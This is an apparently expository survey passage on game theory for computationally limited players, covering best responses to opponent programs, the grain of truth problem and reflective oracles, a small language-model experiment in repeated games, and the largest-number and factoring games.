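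A player who discounts the future and has the opponent's code can get as close to the best total as it likes. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, it can run the code against every possible sequence of 100 moves and follow the sequence that earns the most. The later rounds are worth at most 50 × 0.9¹⁰⁰ points, or about 0.0013, so the plan falls short of the best total by no more than that. This holds for every computable opponent, including Nachbar and Zame's. No program can play an exact best response to some of these opponents, but I doubt that many players would care about so small a loss.

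Fortnow and Whang's negative result covers the limit as the discount factor approaches 1, where players become more patient and have to look further ahead. No single program stays close to the best payoff for every discount factor near 1, although for each discount factor some program does.

The larger obstacle is that a best response may be impossible to find in practice, even if it exists as a program. There are 2¹⁰⁰ sequences of 100 moves, about 10³⁰, and no computer can try them all.

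### Limits on time and memory

*Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines* (Chen, Tang and Wang, 2017) studies how hard it is to find a best response when the opponent's computing resources are limited. It enforces a time limit on the opponent's program, because no general method can check whether a program always finishes in time. If the program hasn't produced a move when time runs out, the opponent defects.

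With a polynomial time limit and a match of fixed length, a best response always exists and is easy to play once the player has the list of moves, but finding that list can be very hard. Chen and colleagues prove that deciding whether any strategy can reach a given total is NP-complete. A player can quickly check whether a proposed list of moves reaches the total, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds such a list in every case.

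Their proof uses an opponent that contains a logical formula. The opponent treats the player's opening moves as true or false values for the formula's variables. If those values make the formula true, it cooperates for the rest of the match, and otherwise it defects. With 50 variables there are about 10¹⁵ combinations to try. This resembles the password machine from the previous section, except that reading the code helps much less, because it reveals only the formula and the player still has to solve it.

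A stronger opponent makes the search for a best response harder still. If the opponent can solve NP-complete problems instantly, the search moves up to the next level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly hard classes of problems. The same pattern holds at every level, so the player always needs to work one level above the opponent. In an earlier version of the work, Chen and Tang (2015) point out that the hierarchy as a whole is closed, meaning that if the opponent's strategy belongs to it, so does the task of finding a best response.

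Nachbar and Zame looked for a closed class of this kind, but neither automata nor Turing machines qualified. Limiting memory works better, at least in matches of fixed length. Chen and colleagues show that if the opponent's memory is polynomial in the length of the match, a player with polynomial memory can find a best response.

Another kind of opponent stores only N bits between rounds and can't reread the whole history. After each round, it computes its next move and the new bits from the old bits and the player's last move. This opponent is an automaton with up to 2ᴺ states, but a compact rule can describe it. Finding a best response again takes only polynomial memory.

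A polynomial amount of memory can still be much more than the opponent has. If the player must use the same kind of note-taking program, no fixed multiple of the opponent's size (plus a small allowance for the length of the match) is always enough for a best response, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. Even a player with a thousand times the opponent's memory may therefore be unable to play a best response.

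### Equilibria that depend on a known limit

When both players know that both are limited, the limit also changes which pairs of strategies are equilibria. Chen and colleagues require each player's strategy to be a best response among the strategies that the limit allows. They show that in an endless match, raising the limit enough creates some equilibria and destroys others.

The new equilibria use an opponent like Dargaj and Simonsen's, with questions that a program can answer within the higher limit but not the lower one. A player who answers them all is in equilibrium with this opponent under the higher limit, but that player's strategy isn't available under the lower limit.

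An equilibrium can exist only under the lower limit. Suppose the opponent lets the player choose in the first round between an easy match and a match with questions. The easy match alternates between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, for an average of 2 a round. The match with questions averages 3 a round if the player answers every question correctly and 1 otherwise. A player under the lower limit would eventually get a question wrong, so the easy match is the best choice. If the limit rises, the player should switch to the match with questions, so the old pair of strategies is no longer an equilibrium.

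The same construction works between ordinary programs and players with no computational limit. A pair of programs can be in equilibrium as long as both players must use programs, even though a player who could answer uncomputable questions would want to switch. This kind of equilibrium depends on each side being right about what the other can compute. If the player in the easy match secretly has more computing time than the limit allows, it can move to the better match.

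Limiting players' computing power can also make equilibria easier to find. *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2013) defines a form of subgame-perfect equilibrium for such players and shows how to find one efficiently in repeated games, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

Limiting a program's length has an effect similar to limiting an automaton's states. Chen and colleagues cite a 2005 result by Lacôte that cooperation can survive in a prisoner's dilemma of known length if and only if the shortest program for one player's strategy is substantially shorter than the number of rounds. A player who knows that the opponent's code is short compared with the match therefore has some reason to try cooperating, even if the opponent is fully rational within that limit.

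## Two players who each try to learn the other's strategy

So far, usually only one player has learned, while the other ran a fixed program. When both learn, each player's moves depend on its beliefs about the other, and an assumption that works well against simple programs can fail.

Suppose a matcher and an evader play repeated matching pennies, and each assumes that the other is tossing a coin with some fixed but unknown bias. Each expects the side that the other has shown more often, or heads if the counts are equal. The matcher plays the side it expects, and the evader plays the opposite. The evader then shows tails for three rounds, heads for seven, tails for eleven and heads for fifteen, which no biased coin is likely to do. The matcher loses 16 of these 36 rounds, although predicting that the evader would repeat its last move would have been wrong at most four times in this sequence.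 Both players made the mistake of not considering opponents as complicated as themselves.

A longer list of candidates doesn't solve this. The voting pursuer described earlier needed about a million steps to consider programs that choose a move within 1,000 steps. If the evader votes in the same way, neither player is on the other's list. If both extend their lists to programs that take a million steps, each will need about a billion steps to vote, which again makes it too slow to be on the other's list. Removing the time limit doesn't help either. A player who used the simplicity prior exactly wouldn't be a program, so an opponent with the same prior would give it no weight.

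The players need a set of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same set. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues call the search for a reasonably large set of this kind the grain of truth problem and trace it to a 1993 paper by the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer.

### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

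Kalai and Lehrer consider players who repeat one game forever, discount future payoffs, see each other's moves and know their own payoffs. Each player starts with a belief about the other's strategy and updates it by Bayes' rule, which gives more weight to strategies under which the observed moves were likely. Each always plays a best response to its current belief. Neither has to know the other's payoffs or assume that the other is rational.

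If both beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that each player gives positive weight to the other's true strategy, then for any ε > 0 there comes a time, with probability 1, after which the players behave almost as they would in an ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player could gain more than ε by switching strategies. The theorem also holds under the slightly weaker condition that any event a player considers impossible actually has probability zero.

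The proof has two steps. First, the players' forecasts become accurate, because each surprising move shifts weight towards the true strategy, as in the error bound for the simplicity prior. Second, a best response to a nearly accurate forecast is nearly a best response to the opponent's real strategy. The forecasts only have to be accurate about what actually happens, so a player who never defects may stay wrong forever about how the other would punish a defection.

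Kalai and Lehrer illustrate the condition with a family of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy cooperates until a fixed round t, or until either player defects if that happens sooner, and then defects forever. Ordinary grim trigger is the member of the family with t infinite.

Suppose each player gives probability 1/2 to the other playing ordinary grim trigger, 1/4 to a planned defection in round 1, 1/8 to one in round 2, and so on. With the usual payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9, defecting at once earns 13 on average, while cooperating until the other defects earns about 20.5. The risk of a planned defection falls with every round of cooperation, so neither player ever has a reason to defect first. Both therefore play ordinary grim trigger, and each player's probability that the other is doing so rises from 50% at the start to 99.9% after ten rounds.

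Suppose each player is 99% sure that the other plans to defect in round 5, and gives the remaining 1% to ordinary grim trigger. The best response is to defect one round earlier, so each player sees the other defect in round 4, which it had considered impossible. Bayes' rule would then require dividing by zero, so the players have no updated belief. If each had given even a tiny weight to defection beginning in each possible round, both would have correctly concluded that the other would defect from then on.

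One family of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma consists of those that defect forever once either player has defected. They differ only in when they defect first, if at all. A belief that gives every strategy in this family some probability always contains a grain of truth, because the best response to it is also in the family. After any defection the opponent will defect forever, so the player should do the same. Before that, the player only has to decide when to defect first, if at all. But the family applies only to this game, and it leaves out strategies as common as tit for tat.

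### Two impossibility results

John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that in many games no set of strategies can meet four conditions at once. In the summary by Wyeth and colleagues, these are:

1. Each player learns to predict the other's moves.
2. The set still contains a strategy after simple changes to it, such as swapping heads and tails.
3. For every strategy in the set that randomises, the set also contains a deterministic one that only makes moves to which the first gives more than some minimum probability.
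4. Each player always has a nearly best response in the set.

The result covers games in which no move is always at least as good as the others, and in which a player who picks a fixed move can guarantee less than one who knows the odds of the opponent's moves. In matching pennies, for example, a fixed move guarantees only −1, while a player who knows the odds earns at least 0. The result doesn't cover the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is always better in a single round.

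In matching pennies, the contradiction arises roughly as follows. If the matcher uses a nearly best response from the set, the third condition provides a deterministic version of it, and the second provides a strategy for the evader that computes what this version will play and does the opposite. This evader wins every round, but a matcher that learned to predict it would win almost every round. The matcher must therefore fail either to predict the evader or to respond well. This is the same diagonal argument as in the halting game, with the player's own best response in place of H.

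Dean Foster and Peyton Young reached a similar conclusion in 2001 by adding a small random amount, which can be any real number in some range, to each payoff. Suppose the matcher wins 1.01 instead of 1 when both coins show heads. If it cares only about the current round, it is indifferent between heads and tails only if it expects heads with probability exactly 2/4.01, or about 0.49875. Any other forecast makes one move strictly better, and a rational matcher will play that move for certain.

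If the matcher fixed its beliefs before learning its payoffs, those beliefs produce one forecast for each possible record of past moves, so there are only countably many forecasts. The matcher randomises only if a forecast makes it exactly indifferent between its two moves, and a randomly drawn real-valued payoff has zero chance of making that true for any of them. The same holds for the evader, so neither player ever randomises. If they could predict each other's moves, the one about to lose would switch. With probability 1, they therefore don't learn to predict each other and don't approach the equilibrium.

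Both results depend on the fact that a rational player in matching pennies never has a positive reason to randomise, since heads and tails have the same expected payoff in equilibrium. A set of strategies that solves the grain of truth problem for this game has to produce exact ties between the two choices and make the players randomise when ties occur. According to Wyeth and colleagues, it took 22 years to find the first nontrivial set that does this.

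### Reflective oracles

The solution relies on an oracle, an imaginary device that a program can consult for answers that no program could compute. An oracle for the halting problem wouldn't be enough, because it would let a player predict any ordinary program but not an opponent that also consults the oracle.

Fallenstein and colleagues define a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that consult the same oracle. A program can query it about whether the probability that program M outputs 1 is greater than p. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

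This last rule blocks the diagonal argument. Let M be a program that queries the oracle on whether M outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 on a yes and 1 on a no. If the oracle returns yes with probability r, M outputs 1 with probability 1 − r. If r were below 1/2, M would output 1 with probability above 1/2, so the oracle would have to return yes every time, making r equal to 1, a contradiction. If r were above 1/2, the oracle would have to return no every time, making r equal to 0, which is also a contradiction. So r must be 1/2, and M then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, the case in which the oracle may answer randomly.

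A program can narrow down another program's probability to any precision by querying the oracle about one half, then about a quarter or three quarters, and so on. But it can never confirm that the probability is exactly one half, so it can't use that fact to contradict the oracle.

Two programs can use the oracle to play a single round of matching pennies, with a win worth 1 and a loss worth 0. Each player has a helper program that outputs 1 with probability (a − b + 1)/2, where a is the player's expected payoff from heads and b its expected payoff from tails. This probability is above one half exactly when heads is the better move. The player asks the oracle whether the probability is above one half, and shows heads if the answer is yes. The helper has to run the other player's program to work out the payoffs, but that program only asks the oracle one question, so the players don't simulate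 each other forever.

If the evader shows heads with probability q, the matcher's helper outputs 1 with probability q. If the matcher shows heads with probability r, the evader's helper outputs 1 with probability 1 − r. If q were above one half, the oracle would have to make the matcher show heads every time. The evader's helper would then output 1 with probability 0, so the evader would always show tails and q would be 0, which is a contradiction. Assuming q is below one half leads to a similar contradiction. So q must be one half, and by the same reasoning, so must r.

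Each player asked which move was better, and neither chose to randomise. The randomness came from the oracle's answers to a question with no definite answer. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium of a game corresponds to some reflective oracle. So in a game with several equilibria, the oracle determines which one the players reach.

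### A set that contains its own best responses

These players know each other's programs. In 2016, Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein extended the idea to players who have to learn what they are facing. Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, later published a fuller version. They explain that the 2016 paper concentrated on unknown games and didn't fully prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem.

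Their set contains every strategy that a program can carry out with coin flips and a reflective oracle, including every computable strategy. Programs that might run forever caused trouble in matching pennies, but they don't here, because the oracle distributes the missing probability among the possible moves. Every program therefore defines a complete strategy, and a player can list all the strategies in the set, whereas no program can list all the ordinary programs that always answer.

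To form a belief about the opponent, the player weights each program on the list, perhaps by the simplicity prior, and combines their strategies into a mixture. Wyeth and colleagues construct a mixture that is itself in the set and gives a grain of truth to every member. The player then has to find the best move against it. An ordinary program could estimate the value of each move ever more precisely, but it could never confirm that two moves were exactly tied, so it might never move. With the oracle, the player can ask which move is better and get an answer even when there is a tie, so the best response is also in the set.

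Each player's belief gives positive weight to the other's best response, so Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to any computable game that the players know and repeat forever. In matching pennies, players who care almost entirely about the current round may start out playing differently, but they end up close to fair coin flips. Wyeth and colleagues remark that a player who has noticed that an opponent in rock-paper-scissors usually chooses rock might naturally choose paper.

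Nachbar's result doesn't apply to the set because the set fails his third condition. It includes a strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle for the next move of program t on the list and plays the opposite. This strategy disagrees at least once with every deterministic strategy in the set, so none of them can replace it. Foster and Young's argument doesn't apply because it requires payoffs that can be any real number, while the payoffs here must be computable. The oracle can also produce exact ties, because it fills in outputs for programs that might never produce one, and the way it fills them in affects the forecasts.

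### When the players don't know the game

Kalai and Lehrer's players know their own payoffs. If a player also has to learn the game, playing the best response to its beliefs may not be enough, because it may never try the moves that would correct those beliefs. In an earlier example, a player thought there was a 30% chance that its opponent always cooperated and a 70% chance that it played grim trigger. That player would cooperate forever and never find out which strategy it faced.

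A player using Thompson sampling explores by drawing one possible environment at random from its current beliefs, playing the best strategy for that environment for a while, and then drawing again. Each spell lasts until the rounds after it carry no more than a small share of the discounted weight that remained when the spell began. With a discount factor of 0.9, a spell lasts 7 rounds if that share is one half, 22 if it is a tenth, and 44 if it is a hundredth. The share shrinks towards zero during the match, so the spells grow longer.

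Wyeth and colleagues prove that players who use this method with a shared reflective oracle approach equilibrium in every computable game. For any ε > 0, the probability that each player is within ε of a best response tends to 1. The players don't have to know the rules, or even that other players exist, and the game can go on forever without repeating.

However, the theorem measures each player against the best it could do from the current point in the match. The player in the example draws "always cooperates" about three times in ten, and then defects. If the opponent is playing grim trigger, defecting forever is the best response after that, so the player counts as successful even though it earns 1 point a round instead of 3.

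### What "limit-computable" promises

Wyeth and colleagues describe their strategies as limit-computable. A number is limit-computable if some program can produce a series of guesses that converges on it. The simplicity prior's predictions are an example.

An ordinary program can therefore approximate these strategies to any desired accuracy if it runs long enough. But the player can't tell how long that will take or how far off its current approximation is. A player who has to move within a minute must use whatever approximation it has by then, and the convergence theorems don't cover such a player. The theorems also don't bound the number of rounds before play is close to equilibrium.

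All the players must also consult the same reflective oracle. In a game that two players win if they both go left or both go right, one oracle may send both players left, and another may send both right. If the players consult different oracles, each may follow their own correctly and still lose because they went in different directions. Wyeth and colleagues concede that this assumption is hard to justify, but speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture.

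### Choosing from a short menu of strategies

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) needs no oracles because it gives each player a finite set of strategies that the opponent might be using. The player draws one strategy from its current beliefs and plays a best response to it, which is Thompson sampling over the opponent's strategies. If payoffs range from 0 to 1, responding to one draw instead of the whole belief lowers the player's expected payoff by at most the probability that two independent draws differ. For example, if one strategy has 90% of the weight and another has 10%, the loss is at most 0.18.

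Kang proves that play eventually comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium if each menu includes the opponent's true strategy and the evidence eventually rules out every candidate that would call for a different response. The theorem also excludes games in which every player would do worse by announcing a fixed move than by learning the odds of the opponent's most damaging mixed strategy. Prediction and good play can still conflict in these games. Matching pennies is excluded, but the prisoner's dilemma is not, because a player who announces defection earns 1, which is also the worst payoff an opponent can force on a player who knows the odds.

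Kang tested the method with two copies of an open language model, Qwen 3.5-27B, in five repeated games. Each setting had 20 matches of at least 200 rounds. The model either chose its moves directly, predicted the opponent's next move and responded to it, or identified the opponent's strategy from a menu and picked the reply that did best in simulated play. For the second and third rows below, a prompt also described a cooperative strategy and told the model to expect the opponent to follow it. The table gives the prisoner's dilemma results for rounds 190 to 200.

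| Share of rounds with | Direct choice | Predicting the next move | Identifying the strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Any equilibrium moves** | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **The cooperative moves described in the prompt** | 0% | 0% | 99.5% |
| **The same, with payoffs learned from noisy results** | 0% | 15% | 72.7% |

The first row is a weak test because mutual defection counts as success. The second row shows a large difference between methods, and the other four games gave nearly the same result. Looking only one move ahead gives a model no reason to cooperate, but comparing whole strategies does. The prompt supplied the right belief about the opponent, so the experiment tests whether a model can act on such a belief, not whether two models would arrive at matching beliefs by themselves.

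Kang's theorem also doesn't resolve the original difficulty. Kang correctly points out that an opponent who learns still follows one fixed rule, since its prior and its method of updating determine how it responds to any record. But the theorem requires this rule to be on the player's menu, and a short menu of simple strategies doesn't include the opponent's rule, which is "draw a strategy from a short menu, respond to it, and update".

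### A rational opponent with unknown payoffs

In *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2025) have one player, the learner, commit first to a rule for the whole match, so neither player has to form beliefs about the other's beliefs. The opponent reads the rule and plays whatever sequence of moves earns it the most. The learner can't read the opponent's code and doesn't know its payoffs, but it has a list of k possible sets of payoffs and a probability for each.

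The method treats each of the learner's rules as a menu of the long-run mixtures of the game's outcomes that the opponent can bring about against that rule. The opponent will choose its favourite mixture from the menu. A menu is possible only if, for every mix of moves by the opponent, it includes the result of that mix against some mix of moves by the learner.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner could cooperate in a third of the rounds as long as the opponent always cooperates, and defect forever if the opponent ever defects. An opponent who always cooperates then earns an average of 1 a round, the same as from mutual defection, so a slightly more generous rule is enough to make cooperating its better choice. The learner earns about 4.33 a round, compared with 3 from mutual cooperation.

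But the learner may not know whether mutual defection is worth 1 or 2 to the opponent. To satisfy an opponent for whom it is worth 2, the learner would have to cooperate in two thirds of the rounds and would earn 3.67. The harsher rule earns 4.33 if the value is 1 but only 1 if the value is 2, so it is better only if the learner is more than 80% sure that the value is 1. Offering both deals doesn't help, because every opponent would take the more generous one.

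Finding the best rule is easier if it must have no regret, meaning that its regret per round shrinks to zero whatever the opponent does. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues can then find it exactly, in time polynomial in the number of moves and the number of possible opponents. But in the prisoner's dilemma, this requirement greatly lowers the learner's score. Whenever the learner cooperated, defecting would have earned at least one point more, so a learner with no regret must defect almost always. The opponent then defects too, and the learner earns 1 point per round.

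This problem also arises in games other than the prisoner's dilemma. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues cite work showing that in some games, multiplicative weights, the voting method with coin flips described earlier, is never the best rule to commit to, whatever the learner believes about the opponent's payoffs. They also cite an auction in which the seller can take everything a bidder stands to gain if the bidder uses certain low-regret rules.

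Without the no-regret requirement, the learner can get within ε of the best average payoff, but the time needed grows exponentially with the smaller of the number of possible opponents and the number of outcomes in the game. Deciding whether any rule can hold each possible opponent to a given payoff is a key part of the problem, and it is NP-hard.

A learner that wants the best result against the worst opponent on the list has an easier task. It can start by aiming for an optimistic menu and aim lower whenever the opponent's play shows that it can't achieve that menu. Its average approaches the best possible guarantee without the learner ever calculating it.

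All of these results assume that the opponent can read the learner's rule. If neither player can read the other's code, an opponent may defect once to see how the learner responds. The learner in the example would then defect forever, and both would earn 1 a round.

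## Largest-number and factoring games: when time to compute is limited

In the largest-number game, two players each submit a program without seeing the other's. Each program runs on its own and prints a whole number, and the player with the larger number scores 1. If they tie, each player scores one half. A player whose program never stops scores 0.

With unlimited time to compute, no program is best, because for any program, another prints a number one larger. Randomising doesn't help either, because whatever distribution the opponent draws its program from, some number is large enough to win almost every time. The game therefore has no equilibrium, for the same reason as in Brand and Dowe's matching pennies between programs that always halt.

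A limit on the opponent's running time changes this. If the opponent's program has at most n bits and runs for at most T steps, the player can run every such program for T steps and print the largest output plus one. For n = 20 and T = 1,000, this takes about two billion steps, the same as for the capped simplicity prior. If a program can write only one digit per step, the player can skip the search and print T + 1 nines, which is larger than anything the opponent can print in T steps, however long its program is. The search is still useful if a single step can do more, such as multiply two long numbers.

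Either reply takes more steps than the opponent has. If both players have T steps and write one digit per step, each should write a nine at every step, and they tie. A player with one extra step always wins. If computing longer carries no penalty, a player should use all the time available and doesn't need to estimate the opponent's T.

### When only the length of the program is limited

If the player knows n but not T, the reply has to beat the largest output of any halting program of at most n bits. This maximum is a form of the Busy Beaver function, which came up in the halting game as a count of steps. No program can compute it for every n. Suppose a 900-bit program could, and that another 100 bits would make it compute the value for n = 10,000 and print that value plus one. This 1,000-bit program would then print a larger number than any halting program of at most 10,000 bits, including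 itself, which is impossible.

The player can run all the programs in parallel and track the largest output so far, but, as in the halting game, a program that is still running may later halt with a larger one.

Mathematicians have determined the most steps that a Turing machine with up to five states can take before halting. The maximum is 1, 6, 21 and 107 steps for machines with one to four states respectively (Quanta Magazine, 2025), and 47,176,870 for five states, as given earlier. A machine writes at most one symbol per step, so if the opponent's number is the count of 1s that a five-state machine leaves on its tape, the player is sure to win by printing 47,176,871.

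With six states, no known number guarantees the player a win. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, the best machine known in 1964 left 35 ones on its tape. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that the record for steps stood at 10³⁶,⁵³⁴ until 2022, when Pavel Kropitz raised it to a tower of fifteen 10s, each the exponent of the one below. A contributor called mxdys found the current champion in June 2025. Its output is larger than the number reached by building a tower of eight 10s, then a second tower with as many 10s as the value of the first, and then a third with as many 10s as the value of the second. A player who trusted the 1964 record would have lost to any later champion.

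Finding the true maximum also requires settling whether a machine called Antihydra ever stops. According to BusyBeaverWiki, this problem resembles the Collatz conjecture, an open question about what happens when you repeatedly halve a number if it is even, or triple it and add 1 if it is odd.

Other programming languages reach enormous numbers with even shorter programs. *The Largest Number Representable in 64 Bits* (Tromp, 2026) uses the lambda calculus, a minimal language in which everything is a function. One 49-bit lambda calculus program produces a number larger than Graham's number, which has far too many digits to write out in the observable universe. Mathematicians know the exact maximum only for programs of up to 36 bits.

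A player who may use a longer program than the opponent still has a good chance of winning. The largest output Tromp knows of from a program of at most 64 bits comes from a 61-bit program, and he mentions a 100-bit program whose output is far larger. The 100-bit program would very probably beat an opponent limited to 64 bits, although nobody has ruled out a 64-bit program that does better.

Another approach is to search a language in which every program is guaranteed to stop. Ralph Loader won a contest for short programs with an entry that could work through every program in such a language up to a certain length. A reply found this way is computable, but it is only guaranteed to beat opponents whose programs could be written in that language within that length.

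### Programs that run each other

Now suppose each program receives the other's code as input. A player could submit a "copier", which runs the other program and prints its output plus one. It beats any program that stops when matched against it. Two copiers run each other forever and both players earn nothing, but neither player can gain by switching, because no program beats a copier.

Two copiers are therefore an equilibrium. So is a copier against a program that prints a fixed number, since the copier wins and its opponent can't do better. Letting the programs read each other gives the game equilibria even with unlimited computing time.

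With three players, ignoring the other programs can be an advantage. If two players submit programs that each run both of the others and print the sum of their outputs plus one, these two programs run each other forever, and the third player wins by printing any positive number. A program can avoid this loop by running the others for R steps and printing R if they haven't finished. If all three players do this, the one who chose the largest R wins, so they are again competing to name the largest number.

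### Why "polynomial time" isn't enough of a limit

*On the Non-Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Resource-Bounded Players* (Halpern, Pass and Reichman, 2015) recreates the largest-number game for players who must run in polynomial time. Each player's number of steps can grow no faster than a fixed power of n, the size of the game, but the player may choose any power.

Both players receive the same puzzles and compete to solve the most. Each puzzle hides a secret string of bits behind a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. When n = 1,024, there are ten puzzles, with secrets of 10, 20, 30, ..., 100 bits. Trying every possible secret takes about a thousand attempts for the first puzzle, a million for the second and a billion for the third. In general, puzzle i takes about nⁱ attempts.

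A player with about n³ steps can solve roughly three puzzles, and an opponent with about n⁴ steps can solve a fourth. Both run in polynomial time, and either could raise the exponent again, so there is no equilibrium. The proof assumes that some one-way functions take exponential time to reverse. Knowing only that an opponent runs in polynomial time doesn't tell the player how long to work. The player needs to know the exponent or an actual limit on the number of steps.

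### The factoring game

Ben-Sasson, Kalai and Kalai, in *An Approach to Bounded Rationality*, introduced a game in which even a very rough idea of the opponent's speed can be enough. One player, the setter, names an n-bit number, and the other, the factorer, tries to find its prime factors. The factorer wins 1 from the setter if it succeeds and loses 1 if it fails.

With unlimited time, the factorer always wins, because it can try every possible divisor up to the square root of the number. The setter can produce a 2,048-bit number almost instantly, but factoring it this way could require trying up to about 10³⁰⁸ divisors. Faster methods exist, although no published method for ordinary computers has a running time that grows only polynomially with the length of the number.

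The setter therefore wins in practice if factoring is hard on average, meaning that there is a fast way to generate random numbers that no polynomial-time method can factor more than a negligible share of the time. A few rare hard numbers wouldn't be enough, because the setter has to find them quickly. Mathematicians believe factoring is hard in this sense but haven't proved it.

The setter needs to know very little about the factorer's program. If the program tries every divisor, every two extra bits double its work. If it is a million times faster than expected, 40 more bits cancel the advantage. Faster factoring methods require a larger margin, but writing a longer number takes the setter little effort. In the largest-number game, by contrast, a player who underestimates the opponent by a single step can lose.

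A mistake about the factorer's method would be more serious, because a factorer with a polynomial-time method, or a large quantum computer running Shor's algorithm, could factor much longer numbers in the time allowed.

### Putting a price on each program

In a standard analysis, the factorer wins the factoring game because computation carries no penalty. Ben-Sasson and colleagues instead assign a penalty to each available strategy and subtract it from the player's payoff.

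In their example, two players each choose a chess program before competing for $100,000. Program A costs $10,000 and the stronger program B costs $50,000. The table shows each player's average earnings after costs, in thousands of dollars, with White's first.

| | Black buys A | Black buys B |
|---|---|---|
| **White buys A** | 45, 35 | 3, 37 |
| **White buys B** | 43, −3 | 1, −1 |

Program B raises White's chance of winning by 38 percentage points whatever Black buys, which is worth $38,000, less than the extra $40,000 B costs. It raises Black's chance by 42 points, so it is worth buying for Black. White therefore buys A, Black buys B, and Black wins 87% of the time, even though White would have the advantage if both bought the same program.

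Neither player needs a belief about the other in this example, because each has a best choice that doesn't depend on the other's. In the factoring game, the setter does need a belief about the factorer. Winning instead of losing is worth 2 to the factorer, so it should buy a factoring program only if the price is below 2. The setter has to choose n large enough that a program that factors n-bit numbers costs this particular opponent more than 2.

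Players in a repeated game may be able to learn enough without knowing each other's costs. Ben-Sasson and colleagues show that in a two-player game with a fixed total payoff before costs, no-regret players approach equilibrium even if they observe only their own payoffs. A player can't change the opponent's costs, so the game has the same best responses as one in which each player pays its costs to the other.

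A price in this model depends only on the player's own strategy, so the model can include the cost of buying a factoring program but not a charge for computer time that depends on the number the setter chose.

### Discounting by computing time

In *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time*, Fortnow and Santhanam (2009) reduce a player's payoff with every step its own program takes. After t steps, a payoff of u is worth u(1 − δ)ᵗ, where δ is the player's discount rate. The repeated games discussed earlier used the same formula with t counting rounds of play. Here t counts computation steps, so the discount applies even if each player moves only once.

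The rate depends on both how patient the player is and how fast its computer runs. Suppose a payoff loses half its value after one second. Then δ is a little under one in a million for a computer that performs a million steps a second, and a little under one in a trillion for a computer a million times faster.

In their version of the factoring game, the winner gets 2 and the loser gets 1 before discounting. If the factorer gives up at once, it keeps almost all of its 1. If it succeeds after one second, its 2 has shrunk to 1, so factoring is worthwhile only if it takes less than a second. If the setter has the slower computer and spends one step on each bit, it loses only about 0.003 of its payoff of 2 on a 2,048-bit number.

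Fortnow and Santhanam study what happens as both discount rates approach zero, which represents computers getting faster. They look for equilibria, meaning pairs of programs in which neither player would gain in the limit by switching to another fixed program. If a polynomial-time method can factor nearly all the numbers from every fast generator, the factorer gets 2 in every equilibrium. If factoring is hard on average, there is also an equilibrium in which the setter names a long random number, the factorer gives up at once, and the setter gets 2.

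Even if factoring is hard, there is an equilibrium in which the setter names 2 and loses. Fortnow and Santhanam argue that the setter would naturally choose the equilibrium that is better for it, because it moves first.

Both programs receive both discount rates as input, so each player knows the other's speed. But the setter's program uses only its own rate to choose the length of the number. If no polynomial-time factoring method works, the setter only has to believe that the factorer's speed is at most some fixed power of the setter's, without knowing which power.

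A time limit alone doesn't protect the setter if the factorer's program can be any size. For each discount rate, the factorer could write a new program containing a table of every number the setter might realistically name and its factors. Looking up the answer takes little time, so the factorer wins even if factoring is hard. However, the table grows exponentially with the length of the numbers, and no physical computer could store it for 2,048-bit numbers.

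Discounting also gives the largest-number game an equilibrium. As the discount rates approach zero, so do both players' payoffs, because each spends so long producing a huge number that the prize becomes almost worthless. But if one player is known to be much faster, there are equilibria in which that player wins. For example, if the discount rate per step is one in a million for the slower player and one in a trillion for the faster player, a billion steps would reduce the slower player's payoff to almost nothing but the faster player's by only about 0.1%.

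Fortnow and Santhanam point out that under a 100-second deadline, a factorer that needed 101 seconds would fail completely, although the extra second would rarely matter so much in practice. With discounting instead of a deadline, a small error in the setter's estimate of the factorer's speed has only a small effect on the factorer's payoff.

### Charging for any kind of computation

In *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014), the cost of computation can depend on both the program and its input. This cost can reflect running time, memory, program length or the use of random bits. A player's payoff can also depend on the opponent's costs, for example if the player wants to finish first.

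In the first example, a player has to say whether a large number is prime. A correct answer earns $2, a wrong one loses $1,000, and declining to answer earns $1. If computing the answer would cost more than $1, the player should decline. Guessing without computing would be worthwhile only if the guess had more than a 99.9% chance of being right.

A game may have no equilibrium if randomising reduces a player's payoff more than using a fixed move does. In one version of rock-paper-scissors, a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, but the game deducts 1 from a player whose program always makes the same move and 2 from a player whose program randomises. Against any opponent, some fixed move earns at least as much as randomising before these deductions, and so at least 1 more after them. Neither player would therefore randomise in an equilibrium. But if both play fixed moves, at least one of them can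 do better by switching to another move.

Removing the penalty for randomising can restore the equilibrium, but players may still lack the time to randomise exactly. Suppose the first 10,000 steps carry no penalty and the only source of randomness is a fair coin. After k flips, every probability is a multiple of 1/2ᵏ, so no program can make each of the three moves with probability exactly one third in a limited time. But a program can come very close by flipping two coins, assigning a move to three of the four results, and flipping again if the fourth comes up. After ten attempts, the chance of still having no move is less than one in a million.

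A strict time limit can cause the same problem even if computation steps don't reduce the players' payoffs. Halpern and colleagues describe a game in which two programs play matching pennies and then compete to print the most characters before time runs out. Flipping a coin uses a step that could have printed another character, so each player would rather make a fixed move. But if both moves are fixed, one player loses at matching pennies and would do better by switching.

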